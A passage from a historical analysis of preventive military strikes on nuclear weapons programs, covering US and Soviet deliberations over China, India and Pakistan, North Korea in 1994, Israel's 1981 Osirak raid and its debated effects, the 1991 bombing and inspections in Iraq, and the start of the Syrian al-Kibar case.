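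In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a list of ways to coerce China, ranging from diplomacy and propaganda through sabotage, a naval blockade and a South Korean invasion of North Korea to conventional air strikes on the nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear weapon on one selected target. General Curtis LeMay, who had spent years running Strategic Air Command, signed the covering memorandum. He called the use of overt force "unrealistic", since China might sign a test ban under pressure and then ignore it, and an American attack without Soviet approval carried a strong risk of retaliation and escalation. In December the Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack to cause severe damage and delay. It required a great many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants. Nothing seems to have come of that proposal.

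Washington also looked for partners. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler and head of its security services, asked the United States to supply transport and technical help for a commando raid on China's nuclear plants. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and the two sides agreed only to set up a planning group.

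Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union, more than any other country, as a partner against China's nuclear program. A Pentagon official wrote a paper discussing measures up to joint American and Soviet air strikes on the Chinese plants. *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (Unredacted, 2014) records that Foster also raised an "accidental drop" on them, to be arranged with Moscow. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because those who lacked them shouted loudest.

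American intelligence was much better than it had been in 1949, but it still made important mistakes. In February 1961 the Air Force thought China might test late that year, according to a memorandum in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). CIA analysts were closer on the date but wrong about the method. They expected a plutonium bomb and believed that a fuel plant at Baotou was a small plutonium reactor. American aircraft had photographed the Lanzhou enrichment plant in 1959, but in April 1962 the CIA still did not know that it enriched uranium. In 1963 American officials estimated that the plant could hold only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed for weapons-grade uranium, but in January 1964 it produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium. As late as 26 August the analysts thought that China would not test before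 the end of the year, because its supposed reactor could not have made enough plutonium.

These mistakes would have mattered in a raid, because commandos who reached Baotou would have found no reactor. Destroying the plant there would have hurt the program, since it made a uranium compound used to prepare uranium for enrichment, but Lanzhou would have kept operating.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed the main study of an attack on China's nuclear program in April 1964. He compared four methods: an American air attack, a Taiwanese air attack, agents on the ground, and a Taiwanese sabotage team dropped by air. Destroying the targets completely would take too many American flights. Taiwan could not carry out an air raid alone, and the United States could not hide its help. There were no agents in China to use. A team of 100 men could do great damage, but not destroy a plant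 completely. He thought even a successful attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences, making a second attack harder.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let the Chinese test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The advisers also suggested approaching Moscow once more. Ten days later the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who treated a Chinese bomb as something to be accepted. China tested on 16 October, and the debris showed that the bomb contained uranium, which surprised the Americans.

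### Why Washington held back

The likely response to an attack seems to have deterred the United States more than the possibility of undiscovered plants or the short delay an attack would bring. The advisers who rejected an unprovoked strike were willing to consider one if the United States and China were already fighting. In November the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Joint Chiefs that the Chinese plants would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. War in Vietnam would not have revealed undiscovered plants or slowed China's rebuilding, but an attack would have had fewer additional consequences because the United States would already have been at war in the region.

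China could not have struck the American mainland, but the officials feared attacks on Taiwan or on American bases in East Asia, a wider war that President Johnson was trying to avoid, and lasting damage to the country's reputation. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace. Of the five capacities in the attacker's margin, the United States was weak in finding the program and in striking again, but it was weakest in bearing the response without more damage than its leaders would accept.

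How much American officials would risk to stop a Chinese bomb depended on how dangerous they thought it would be. Kennedy had called it intolerable. Robert Johnson argued that it would change little, because American forces could hit China while China could not hit back, and because Chinese leaders were cautious in practice. A delay of four or five years would be worth a great deal if Kennedy was right, but much less if Robert Johnson was. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, objected that losing two or three large cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries that might want the bomb.

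Later events supported Johnson on the first point. Burr and Richelson conclude that China did not turn on its neighbours and that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Rathjens's second point has held up better. India tested in 1974 and Pakistan followed, and the Chinese bomb was one of India's motives. But India's nuclear work was well advanced before 1964, and Johnson estimated that an attack that year would have delayed the Chinese test only until about 1969.

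### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

On 2 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers, who had dug in overnight, ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River on the border between the two countries. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, finds that China's few nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on the decision to attack. Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders concluded instead that a country willing to attack from such a weak position might do anything. When the two sides fought again on 15 March, the Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds.

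By 1969 the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for 20 years and China for less than five. American commanders in the Pacific reported that Moscow had doubled its conventional forces near the border in three years, possibly to prepare for a strike on the Chinese nuclear program, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000). In June the Soviets moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where the crews practised attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. The Soviets could probably have found the main plants without serious difficulty, since their specialists had helped to plan the early program. But China now had weapons too, and an attacker would also have had to find those.

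On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed the Chinese nuclear facilities. Moscow put similar questions to Communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) leaves open whether Davydov was testing reactions to a real plan, helping to frighten China, or both. In September the State Department told President Richard Nixon that the chance of an attack was less than fifty-fifty, and it treated Davydov's question as a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, disagreed about the question, writing in the margin that the Soviets would not ask such things lightly.

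The closest thing to an estimate of the delay also comes from the American side. In June the State Department's Soviet specialists thought a strike unlikely because it could not "permanently remove the Chinese military threat". They also expected a strike to harm the Soviet Union. China had little confidence in its nuclear weapons as a deterrent and relied on its manpower and readiness for a long conventional war. Premier Zhou Enlai told a Pakistani visitor that if the Soviets struck, China would answer with a war that would "know no boundaries". The Soviet Union had an enormous advantage in weapons but no obvious way to end such a war.

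It is unclear how close Moscow came to attacking, but its threat helped bring China to border talks. China had dismissed the nuclear threats made in Soviet broadcasts in March. It took them seriously after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters about the Soviet soundings, and it agreed to talks within weeks. The threat probably also frightened China more than Moscow intended. In October Mao and other leaders left Beijing, fearing a surprise attack, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. Agreeing to border talks did not require China to give up any weapons, and its nuclear program continued, with two tests that year.

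### South Africa and Pakistan

The Soviet Union considered a strike again in the 1970s, when it detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa. Fuhrmann writes that it asked the United States to help attack the Y Plant, where South Africa enriched uranium, but the United States did not respond positively. Soviet missiles could reach South Africa, but they carried nuclear warheads, and a conventional raid so far from home would have been very difficult. The Soviet Union may also have wanted the United States as a partner so that attacking a country with Western ties would not cause a crisis between the superpowers.

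South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, as its white minority government prepared to give up power. Because no one struck the program, South Africa had a small arsenal for roughly a decade, but never used it.

India had larger forces than Pakistan and had tested a nuclear device in 1974. In the 1980s it planned to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, following the model of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi pursued a joint operation with Israel in 1982 and 1984, and her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, did so in 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved a strike but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear that other governments would condemn India. Pakistan had also considered attacking Indian nuclear installations during the 1984 crisis, and Fuhrmann thinks that a raid on Kahuta could well have led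 to war.

Fuhrmann gives no Indian estimate of how long a strike would have delayed Pakistan. Kahuta was probably a chokepoint, so a raid in 1982 might have set the program back several years. By 1987 Pakistan's engineers had more experience with centrifuges and would probably have rebuilt faster. India knew where Kahuta was and could probably have reached it, so fear of the response is the most likely reason it held back. In 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

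Not striking Kahuta may have been the most harmful of the five decisions. Kahuta enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs and was also the base of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A raid would have destroyed machines but not Khan's designs or supplier contacts, so it is hard to say how much of this it would have prevented. It might also have started a war between India and Pakistan, which together had well over 800 million people.

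### North Korea, 1994

The crisis over North Korea began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The main target was Yongbyon, a complex with a plutonium reactor and a reprocessing plant. South Korea had seriously considered raiding it as early as 1991. The United States knew where Yongbyon was, and its aircraft could have reached it and probably wrecked it. But the irregularities suggested that North Korea might already have separated and hidden some plutonium, which bombing the reactor would not have destroyed.

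William Perry, the defense secretary at the time, later wrote that the Clinton administration had considered North Korea's program dangerous and had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The fear of retaliation made any alternative attractive, but his account is evidence that it did not rule out an attack. Seoul, with its millions of people, is within range of North Korean artillery, so South Koreans would have suffered much of the retaliation for an American strike. Taiwan would have been similarly exposed in 1964, as would Western Europe in a war with Stalin. In each case the United States was far stronger than the state it was thinking of attacking, but its allies were close enough to be hit.

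In June 1994, former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and reopened negotiations, which offered an alternative to a strike. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its work at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

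North Korea's freeze on plutonium production lasted about eight years, longer than the four or five years of delay that Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China. The comparison is rough, since a strike on Yongbyon might have caused a longer delay than one on China, and North Korea could have rebuilt the reactor or turned to enrichment. Not striking left North Korea with the plant it later used to make plutonium for bombs, but it also avoided what might have been a very destructive war. The choice looks worse now than it did in 1995 mainly because the agreement failed.

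### The selection problem

These cases affect how much can be learned from the attacks that did take place, because governments are more likely to attack when they know where the plant is, can reach it and expect to survive the response. This selection bias means that the attacks on record include too many easy cases, and their success rate overstates what an attack on a typical program would achieve.

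A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of targets could affect the success rate. Suppose there are ten programs. Three have a single known plant and an owner who can do little to retaliate, and an attack on any of them has an 80% chance of causing a long delay. The other seven have scattered or hidden plants, and the chance is 20%. If governments attack only the first three, the expected success rate is 80%. If they attack all ten, it is 38%, because (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.38.

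The five cases in this section suggest that governments deciding whether to carry out a strike weigh the likely response at least as heavily as the chance of hitting the target. India could probably have wrecked Kahuta, and the United States could probably have wrecked Yongbyon. If governments avoid targets that can hit back or have powerful friends, the attacks they carry out will provoke less retaliation than the average planned attack would have. A record of successful raids that provoked little retaliation is therefore weak evidence of what would have followed a raid on China in 1969.

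Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation does not deter gravely threatened states. If so, frightened governments may attack some difficult targets as well, which would make the bias smaller. Counting abandoned plans, as they did, also reduces the bias, but only for the plans that historians know about. Foster's account of Kennedy's thinking stayed secret until 1994, and a government that dismissed an attack as hopeless in its first discussion may have left no record.

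South Africa gave up its bombs without being attacked. If the United States had helped to destroy the Y Plant in the 1970s and South Africa had later given up the bomb, historians would probably have credited the attack. Judging what an attack achieved requires estimating what the government would have done without it, which is hardest when the program was small and the government had not decided how far to take it.

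## Iraq: the Osirak raid of 1981 and the dismantling after 1991

Iran and Israel each bombed Iraq's main nuclear centre, as American and Soviet officials had considered doing to China's plants in the 1960s. Iran's raid in 1980 did little damage. Israel's raid on 7 June 1981 wrecked a reactor in under two minutes, and people still argue about whether it kept Iraq from the bomb or pushed it towards one. In 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Iraq for six weeks and missed most of its nuclear program, which inspectors then found and dismantled.

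### The reactor and its safeguards

Iraq got its first reactor from the Soviet Union in 1968 and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. At the end of 1974 it began negotiating with France for another. The political scientist Dan Reiter wrote in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the Iraqis wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed to supply a research reactor of its Osiris type, with a small training reactor beside it. The main reactor was rated at 70 megawatts, sat in a pool of ordinary water, and used uranium enriched to 93%. The French called it Osirak, from Osiris and Iraq.

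In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". According to Khidhir Hamza, one of his physicists, Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb in defiance of the treaty.

The reactor was to be closely supervised, on terms that Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, lists in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. French staff would manage the reactor until 1989, automatic cameras would monitor the core, lead seals would secure the fuel rods, and IAEA inspectors would visit every two to four weeks. France would stop supplying fuel if Iraq misused the plant. France also took some secret precautions, which it disclosed to Washington. One was to irradiate the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle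 and harder to turn into a bomb. The National Security Archive thinks this would have worked. It published the American documents in a briefing reprinted in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

Fuel enriched to 93% contains little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. To make plutonium in quantity, the Iraqis would have had to put ordinary uranium into the core, wrap a blanket of it around the core, or both. Reiter cites an estimate that making enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the reactor pool. The operators would also have had to shut the reactor down, rearrange the core and falsify the records while French technicians worked nearby.

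Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced differ by a factor of 25. The table uses the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, and assumes nobody stopped Iraq.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi program, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

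The CIA thought a blanket could raise the reactor's plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but it strongly doubted that Iraq could build one without the IAEA or the French noticing. Other technical evidence points towards the lower figures. A later modification would have limited the reactor to 40 of its 70 megawatts. Mahdi Obeidi, who worked on the Iraqi program, wrote in 2004 that the reactor's aluminium pipes had flaws that would have cost some $25 million to repair.

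### Diplomacy, sabotage and the Iranian raid

Israel tried for several years to stop the project without bombing it. It asked France to cancel the sale and, when that failed, leaked stories to the press portraying the reactor as a bomb factory. It also turned to violence. In April 1979, three days before France was due to ship the reactor core, intruders got into the plant at La Seyne-sur-Mer near Toulon and blew up part of the equipment. Time's *Attack* put the delay at two years. Ramberg counts the operation as a failure because the core survived well enough for the project to continue. Attackers also bombed the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and killers, probably Israeli agents, murdered three scientists or engineers working for Iraq.

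None of this persuaded France or Iraq to give up. In October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin asked his security cabinet to approve an air strike. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and predicted serious political damage. Begin argued that he was preventing another Holocaust, and won approval. He wanted to strike before the reactor started, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material.

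Iran had attacked Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, about ten miles southeast of Baghdad, before the 1981 raid. At dawn on 30 September 1980, eight days into the Iran-Iraq War, four Iranian F-4E Phantoms refuelled in the air near the border and crossed into Iraq. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) recounts that they first climbed to where Iraqi radar could detect them, and that two then dropped low and turned towards Tuwaitha. A CIA report quoted by USC Dornsife found that the attack had hit "only secondary buildings" there.

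After the Iranian raid, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying that the damaged site was unsafe. Israel could use this in its own case for attacking, and critics of the safeguards took it as proof that Iraq could shut inspectors out whenever it liked. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed and could reach the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

### The Israeli raid

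Eight Israeli F-16s and six F-15 escorts took off on the afternoon of 7 June 1981 for Tuwaitha, roughly 1,000 kilometres from their base in the Sinai. The F-16s carried extra fuel tanks instead of refuelling in the air. The aircraft flew low over Jordanian and Saudi territory and, according to FAS, climbed to attack at 17:35. Each F-16 dropped two 2,000-pound bombs. Eight of the 16 bombs hit, according to The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear*. The attack lasted about 80 seconds, and the Iraqi gunners opened fire too late. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died, while Israel lost nobody.

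Begin defended the timing by saying that "later may be too late, perhaps forever", and he thought Saddam might have several bombs within two to four years (*An Israeli strike on Iran would backfire*, The Japan Times, 2012). Even by Begin's estimate, the danger was years away, so the raid was preventive, although the Israeli government called it pre-emptive.

The raid was feasible largely because Iraq had a single important site, above ground, in a known place. Ramberg calls it a "solitary, soft target". France was building it and the IAEA was visiting it, so Israel did not have to search for it. Israeli intelligence still spent five years on the project and obtained blueprints of the whole reactor, according to Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*. Iraq also depended on a foreign supplier to replace the reactor, so Israel needed only one successful raid.

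But a soft target was not enough by itself. Iran had attacked the same site with two aircraft eight months earlier and failed. Israel sent eight bombers, and its pilots had rehearsed the flight and studied the building's plans. Iran had the margin to find and reach the reactor but did not send enough force to destroy it.

Iraq's war with Iran also protected Israel from retaliation. Saddam could not easily open a second front, and no other Arab state went to war over the reactor. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack on 19 June, and that September the IAEA's General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel. The raid surprised Ronald Reagan's administration, although the American ambassador in Israel had warned the Carter administration that one was likely. The United States suspended deliveries of F-16s because Israel had agreed to use them only in self-defence,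 but resumed deliveries within months. According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021), Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed condemning Israel harshly but not punishing it. When IAEA members voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials in September 1982, the American delegation walked out, and the United States stayed away until the following February. Begin's party won an election three weeks after the raid.

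### Did it stop an Iraqi bomb?

Supporters of the raid say that it delayed Iraq's program long enough for Saddam's own mistakes to end it. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. In *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Ford (2004) estimated at least five to ten, but thought that later strikes would gain less time because other states would bury or scatter their plants. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, argued more cautiously that the raid only set the program back, but that Saddam therefore had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait, and the war that followed ended his chances of getting one. On this argument, the delay only had to last until the 1991 war.

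Reiter doubts that there was much of a program to delay. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, the French and the IAEA would probably have caught any attempt to make it there, and France would then have cut off the fuel. France was also moving towards supplying a new fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7%, too low to use directly in a bomb. It shipped about 12 kilograms of 93% enriched uranium in 1980 because Caramel was not yet commercially available. By December 1981 it had decided that any further shipments would be Caramel. Reiter finds no solid evidence that the raid led to that decision, as some people claim. François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become president of France the month before the raid.

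He also argues that the raid made Saddam more determined. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, was a political prisoner at the time. Saddam brought him back in 1981 and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors would confirm that the reactor was in ruins while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants and how to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing.

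Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower route to the bomb. She argued elsewhere that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later got a better, uninspected reactor. She described the program just before the raid as "directionless and disorganized" (quoted in CNAS 2012). Ten years later, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon. The strategist Richard Betts wrote more bluntly that the raid "was not an example of effective delay" (quoted in The Forward's *Lessons of Operation Opera*).

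Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid but lacked an organized effort to build one. Ramberg notes that in captured Iraqi records he repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons against Israel. The physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the wrecked reactor in 1982, told the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program* that Iraq's program had been peaceful before 1981, which is hard to reconcile with those records and with Saddam's 1975 speech. Several of the Iraqi scientists who say that the raid started the program also worked on it, and they look better if Israel drove them to the bomb than if they had been working towards it all along.

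### Staff, money and the delay formula

Critics most often cite Reiter's figures. He writes that after the raid the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, or 17.5 times the staff and 25 times the money. At first sight, the simple model of delay therefore implies that the raid delayed the program only if it made the job more than 17.5 times harder.

These figures may be unreliable. They appear to come from a 2003 television interview with Hamza, and Reiter himself notes that the weapons inspector David Albright, a former colleague of Hamza's, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. The journalist Bob Woodward put the secret program at 5,000 people, according to +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, and Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute writes only of a tenfold increase. The spending figure is also doubtful, because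 the National Security Archive says the war with Iran had left Iraq with limited resources for nuclear research. The program certainly grew a great deal, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

The growth in staff from 400 to 7,000 partly reflects the foreign help Iraq lost because of the raid, as well as greater determination. If Iraq was three years from a bomb in 1981, as the raid's defenders suppose, 400 people would have needed 1,200 person-years to finish. Jafar estimated that the enrichment plant could have supplied a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Thirteen years with 7,000 people is 91,000 person-years, about 76 times as much. Either the old program was much more than three years from a bomb, or the new route was far harder, and both are probably true. French and Italian companies had been doing the difficult engineering, and Iraq's staff numbers did not include their workers. When Iraq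 lost their help, it had to hire thousands of people to do the work itself.

A more useful calculation compares when Iraq would have built its first bomb with and without the raid. The date without the raid is uncertain, so the following table gives four possibilities. The table assumes that, after the raid, Iraq would have built its first bomb in 1994 if Saddam had never invaded Kuwait. The other dates are illustrative.

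| Without the raid | First bomb without the raid | Effect of the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq evades inspectors, makes 4 kg of plutonium a year from 1982, and has a design ready | 1984 | 10 years' delay |
| Iraq gets the same plutonium but has no working design until 1992 | 1992 | 2 years' delay |
| France cuts off the fuel, and Iraq starts the secret program 4 years later than it did | 1998 | 4 years sooner |
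| France cuts off the fuel, and Iraq never starts a secret program | never | created the danger |

The first row is roughly what Israel feared, and it is the least likely. It ignores both the inspectors and the work on the weapon itself. By 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not finished the parts for implosion or worked out how to make a bomb small enough to deliver, and a plutonium bomb would have needed both. Having plutonium would presumably have made the design work more urgent, so the date in that case might fall between those in the first two rows.

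The choice between the last two rows depends on what Saddam would have done without the raid. If inspectors had frustrated him at Osirak, he might well have turned to a secret program anyway, as defenders of the raid suggest. Reiter accepts this possibility but answers that the raid did cause a secret program, and probably sooner. Given what Saddam said in private, the third row seems more likely than the fourth, but his private statements don't show whether he would have waited one year or ten.

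### What the raid's defenders reply

Reiter thinks Tamsett has the best answer to the raid's critics. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which posed problems it could not solve in time, and that Iraq's failure to have a bomb by 1991 shows the raid worked. Iraq had to put people and money into centrifuges and other enrichment methods that it could have put into a secret plutonium reactor. It did try to build one, Project 182, starting in 1985 after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, but more or less abandoned it in 1988.

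Iraq did lose its supplier. Saddam wanted to rebuild, and Saudi Arabia offered to help pay, but European engineers could not return during the war with Iran, and France eventually shelved the project. The later parts of Tamsett's case are weaker. Project 182 never got beyond theoretical studies, and it might not have existed without the raid, since Iraq planned to build it partly from pumps, heat exchangers and generators salvaged from Osirak.

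Iraq could still buy from foreign suppliers after the raid. During the 1980s it bought a high-speed camera from Japan, X-ray equipment from West Germany and, most important, West German centrifuge technology. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 centrifuges. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more each year.

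The raid therefore seems to have destroyed a reactor that probably would not have given Iraq a bomb, and to have started a program that probably would have. Supporters can still say that it removed a small chance of an Iraqi bomb in the 1980s, when Saddam was losing ground to Iran and using chemical weapons. That benefit is hard to dismiss, since nobody can be sure that the French would have kept to their terms for ten years. But the harm would have come in the 1990s. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that Iraq could have succeeded in that decade if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait (a decision Israel did not control), according to VCDNP's report of a seminar on her later book.

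### The bombing of 1991

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered his scientists to take a shortcut to a single bomb by extracting enriched uranium from reactor fuel. The Israeli raid had destroyed the reactor but not its French fuel, which remained in Iraq under IAEA seal along with enriched uranium from the Soviet Union. The scientists had not built the bomb when the Gulf War began.

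The coalition bombed Iraq for 43 days, starting on 17 January 1991. It had more than enough aircraft, and after the first few days the Iraqi air force put up little resistance, with many of its planes fleeing to Iran. Few attackers have ever had a greater advantage in reaching and destroying targets. The bombing badly damaged the well-known nuclear site at Tuwaitha.

The planners of the 1991 air campaign did not know about most of Iraq's nuclear sites. The Gulf War Air Power Survey reported in 1993 that the target list at the start of the campaign contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty, sixteen of which were main facilities. The survey concluded that the program had been larger, closer to a weapon and less vulnerable to precision bombing than American intelligence had realized, and that the air campaign had only inconvenienced it. The U.S. Air Force had commissioned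 the survey and had little reason to play down what bombing had done.

One reason for the failure was the technology. Besides centrifuges, Iraq was using electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as wasteful, and Western analysts were not looking for it. Iraq had also learned to conceal its work, and its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped it avoid detection because inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha but had no right to search elsewhere.

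In 1991 the coalition had far better cameras and far more accurate bombs than American planners had in 1948, and Iraq was much smaller than the Soviet Union. But none of this helped against factories the coalition did not know about, and American planners would have faced a similar problem in the Soviet Union.

### The inspectors

The ceasefire gave the coalition a second chance to dismantle Iraq's nuclear program. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and to let inspectors destroy them. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear part, with help from a United Nations commission. Its inspectors could go to undeclared sites, take samples, seize papers and blow up buildings, none of which ordinary safeguards allowed.

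Iraq resisted inspection. In June 1991 inspectors caught a convoy of trucks carrying away the huge magnets and other equipment for electromagnetic separation, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In September a team found documents on the weapons design in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi guards held the team in the car park for four days, but the inspectors kept the papers. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes how much the extent of the program surprised them.

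In 1992 the inspectors destroyed Al Atheer, Iraq's main centre for designing nuclear weapons, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last of the weapons-usable uranium. Iraq did not admit until August 1995 that it had tried to use the reactor fuel for a weapon, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan and talked to United Nations officials.

Inspectors succeeded where aircraft had failed mainly because they could find what the bombing had missed and because they stayed in Iraq. Since they could visit any building in the country, they might notice a new plant within months. Without them, the coalition would have had to rely on satellites and defectors, and bomb again each time it had a lead.

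Iraq accepted that access because it had just lost a war to a coalition of more than half a million troops, and because the Security Council would not lift a severe trade embargo until the inspectors were satisfied. Even then, it lied to them for four years. Israel could not have imposed anything similar in 1981. Ramberg concludes that air power can slow a determined government, but that ending its program takes people on the ground. Iraq's case supports this, although other governments, such as South Africa's, have ended their programs without being attacked or defeated.

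### The false alarm of 2003

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it for obstructing them, and did not return for four years. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the American intelligence agencies, reported that most agencies believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear program at about the time the inspectors left and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed.

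Much of the evidence concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were a poor fit and more likely meant for artillery rockets. The inspectors went back in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council that after three months the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the program. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days later, partly to stop the suspected program.

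The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991. It found no concerted effort to restart the program, and concluded that Iraq's ability to do so had decayed steadily as equipment disappeared and scientists moved to other work. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2005) quotes, the group also wrote that the loss of the reactor in the Israeli raid, and Iraq's failure to replace it, had "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program". This supports the critics' account of what Iraq did next, but it does not settle whether Iraq would have done the same without the raid.

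American analysts misjudged Iraq in 2003 partly because they had badly underestimated it in 1991, which inclined them to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. American and British aircraft patrolled much of Iraq's airspace throughout the 1990s, so the United States could have hit almost any building it chose, but it could not tell from the air whether there was anything to hit. Saddam made the error easier because he had reasons to leave the matter vague. According to the Survey Group, he worried more about Iran than about the United States and did not want the Iranians to know how weak he was.

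## Syria: the reactor destroyed in 2007

Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, on the night of 5–6 September 2007, 26 years after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Syria had never declared the al-Kibar reactor. President Bashar al-Assad did not retaliate, and no one has shown that he tried to build another reactor. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, had responded to the loss of Osirak with a larger secret program. Syria is therefore the clearest case of a program stopping after a strike, but the civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to say how much the strike contributed.

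### The reactor and its builders

The al-Kibar reactor used gas for cooling and graphite to slow its neutrons. Reactors of this type run on natural uranium, so the owner needs no enrichment plant, and they are good at turning that uranium into plutonium. Iraq had wanted a reactor of this type from France in the 1970s but had to settle for Osirak. American officials estimated in 2008 that al-Kibar could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs in a year of operation.

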